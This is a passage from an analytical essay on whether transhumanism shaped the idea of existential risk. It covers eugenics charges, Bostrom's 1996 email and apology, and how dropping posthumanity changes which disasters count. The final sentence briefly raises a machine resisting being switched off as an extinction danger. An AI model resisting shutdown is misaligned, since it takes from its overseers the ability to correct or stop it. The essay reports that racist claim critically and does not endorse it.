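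In *H+: True Transhumanism*, an earlier essay published by Metanexus, More answered the philosopher Don Ihde, who had accused transhumanists of worshipping paradise and prediction. More replied that Ihde was describing "transhumanists who barely exist (if at all)". The reply fits More's own view of paradise, since he has always wanted improvement without an end point. On prediction, however, it overlooks Kurzweil, the most widely read transhumanist. Critics sometimes attribute Kurzweil's views to the whole movement, and here More does much the same with his own. More grants elsewhere that differing perspectives have formed, though he still finds enough in common to speak of one philosophy.

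A related accusation is that concern about extinction was a disguise for transhumanism. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls that movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She quotes a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, advised his colleagues to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action on safety. The document shows that transhumanists were thinking about their image just as Bostrom was publishing on existential risk. But Bostrom's paper said openly that failing to become posthuman would be a disaster, which he would probably have left out if he were hiding his transhumanism. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accuses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of hiding the same agenda. But Yudkowsky has never concealed his transhumanism, and he is campaigning to ban the kind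 of machine he once founded an institute to build. Steve Fuller makes the opposite complaint, that Bostrom gave transhumanism up.

### Eugenics and the email of 1996

The historical link with eugenics is clear, and Dürr's *Transhumanism* retells Julian Huxley's part in it. But origins prove little by themselves. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation partly to serve eugenics, yet nobody thinks a medical trial is tainted because it uses them. Torres and Gebru need to show that something objectionable in eugenics survives in transhumanism.

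Transhumanists usually reply that they would leave every decision to individuals, whereas eugenicists relied on the state. The difference is large, because American states sterilised tens of thousands of people under compulsory laws, and Sandberg's morphological freedom would have forbidden every one of those operations.

The reply does not cover everything, because eugenicists also used persuasion. In the 1920s they held "fitter family" contests at American fairs, where judges gave medals to families with supposedly superior heredity. Nobody had to enter, but the judges were still telling the public whose children were worth having. An embryo cannot choose its genes, so individual choice here means the choice of parents, and millions of parents with the same prejudices could produce a result that no government had ordered. Transhumanists can avoid the worst of this if they treat enhancement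 as something people may want for themselves or their children, and never as a measure of anyone's worth. That is the principle of morphological freedom, but some transhumanists have at times spoken differently.

Bostrom's 1996 email to the extropians' list is the worst example. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* reproduces part of it. Writing about the effect of blunt language, Bostrom crudely claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He denied being a racist but said most people would take him for one, and he used a racial slur to convey what they would hear.

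In January 2023 Bostrom posted an apology on his website after learning that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. He called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views then or now, and noted that he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it. He condemned the slur and called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education and health care leads to unequal abilities. But on whether genes contribute to differences between groups, he said only that it was not his field and that he would leave the question to others. Many readers found the apology incomplete because they wanted him to reject the email's claim as well as its language. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a central charity in the effective altruism movement, publicly condemned his words.

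Oxford's inquiry found in his favour that August on his beliefs and good faith, but it did not settle whether the apology went far enough.

The email is relevant to a short passage in the 2002 paper, though not to whether a virus could kill everyone. In that passage, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the possible crunches. He noted that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements had fewer children, and that over a long time the species might become less intelligent. This was the central fear of the old eugenicists. He set it aside because measured intelligence had been rising, evolution is slow, and parents would probably be able to choose their children's genes long before it mattered. He did not mention what earlier governments had done out of the same fear. So the eugenics charge has some basis in the founding paper, though in a passage that Bostrom thought unimportant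 and that the rest of the paper does not depend on.

### The definition without posthumanity

The central charge is that transhumanism distorted the idea of existential risk itself. One way to test this is to remove the value placed on posthumanity from the 2002 definition and see which disasters still qualify.

| Outcome | Under the 2002 definition | Without the value placed on posthumanity |
|---|---|---|
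| A pandemic or a war kills everyone | Counts | Counts |
| A superintelligence kills everyone | Counts, although the machine is itself intelligent life from Earth | Counts, with no such puzzle |
| Nobody can ever overthrow a cruel world government | Counts | Counts for anyone who values freedom or happiness |
| Civilisation collapses for good and the survivors live by foraging | Counts | Depends on what one values in civilisation |
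| People live in peace and contentment but never enhance themselves | Counts | Does not count |
| Everyone gradually and willingly becomes posthuman | A success | Depends on whether the species matters, or only its members |

If we remove the transhumanist assumptions from Bostrom's definition of existential risk, the first half, about annihilation, still holds and even becomes clearer, because the puzzle about intelligent machines disappears. The second half, about curtailed potential, holds only partly. "Potential" needs some account of what is worth becoming, and Bostrom's was transhumanist, so we would need another. Cremer and Kemp suggest beginning with futures that people of almost any moral outlook would reject. This would keep permanent tyranny on the list of existential risks but remove contented stagnation.

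Two people who follow Maxipok and agree about every danger can still reach opposite conclusions if only one of them thinks an okay outcome has to include posthumanity. Suppose that superintelligence is the only way to become posthuman, and that people could either build it, with a 10 per cent risk of extinction, or ban it for ever and face a 2 per cent risk from other causes. If an okay outcome has to include posthumanity, the chance of one is at most 90 per cent if people build superintelligence and zero if they ban it. If a contented human future is okay too, the figures are 90 and 98 per cent, and someone who follows Maxipok should support the ban. The idea's transhumanist origins affect policy most here, because they rule out Joy's relinquishment, at least in its permanent form, before anyone has compared the risks. They do not rule out a temporary ban, which is why Yudkowsky can want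 both a posthuman future and a treaty against superintelligence.

Critics also often blame transhumanism for the enormous priority that the field gives to extinction over smaller disasters. That priority comes from the weight the field gives to future people. A 1 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 10 per cent chance that a tenth of humanity dies both mean about 82 million expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive. On Torres's equivalence view, they are roughly equally bad. But if 10¹⁶ people could still be born on Earth, the first risk also means an expected loss of 10¹⁴ future lives, over a million times as many. None of those people has to be posthuman, simulated or living in space. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres quotes, wrote in 1874 that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Those who reject this reasoning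 are disagreeing with a utilitarian position much older than transhumanism.

The subject's transhumanist origins also affect some estimates of the danger. Bostrom never divided his figure of at least 25 per cent among his four classes, so nobody can say how much of it would remain if contented stagnation no longer counted. Estimates of extinction alone, such as those from the 2022 tournament, do not have this problem. Nobody's hope of becoming posthuman affects whether a virus can spread before its victims fall ill or whether a machine will resist being switched off.
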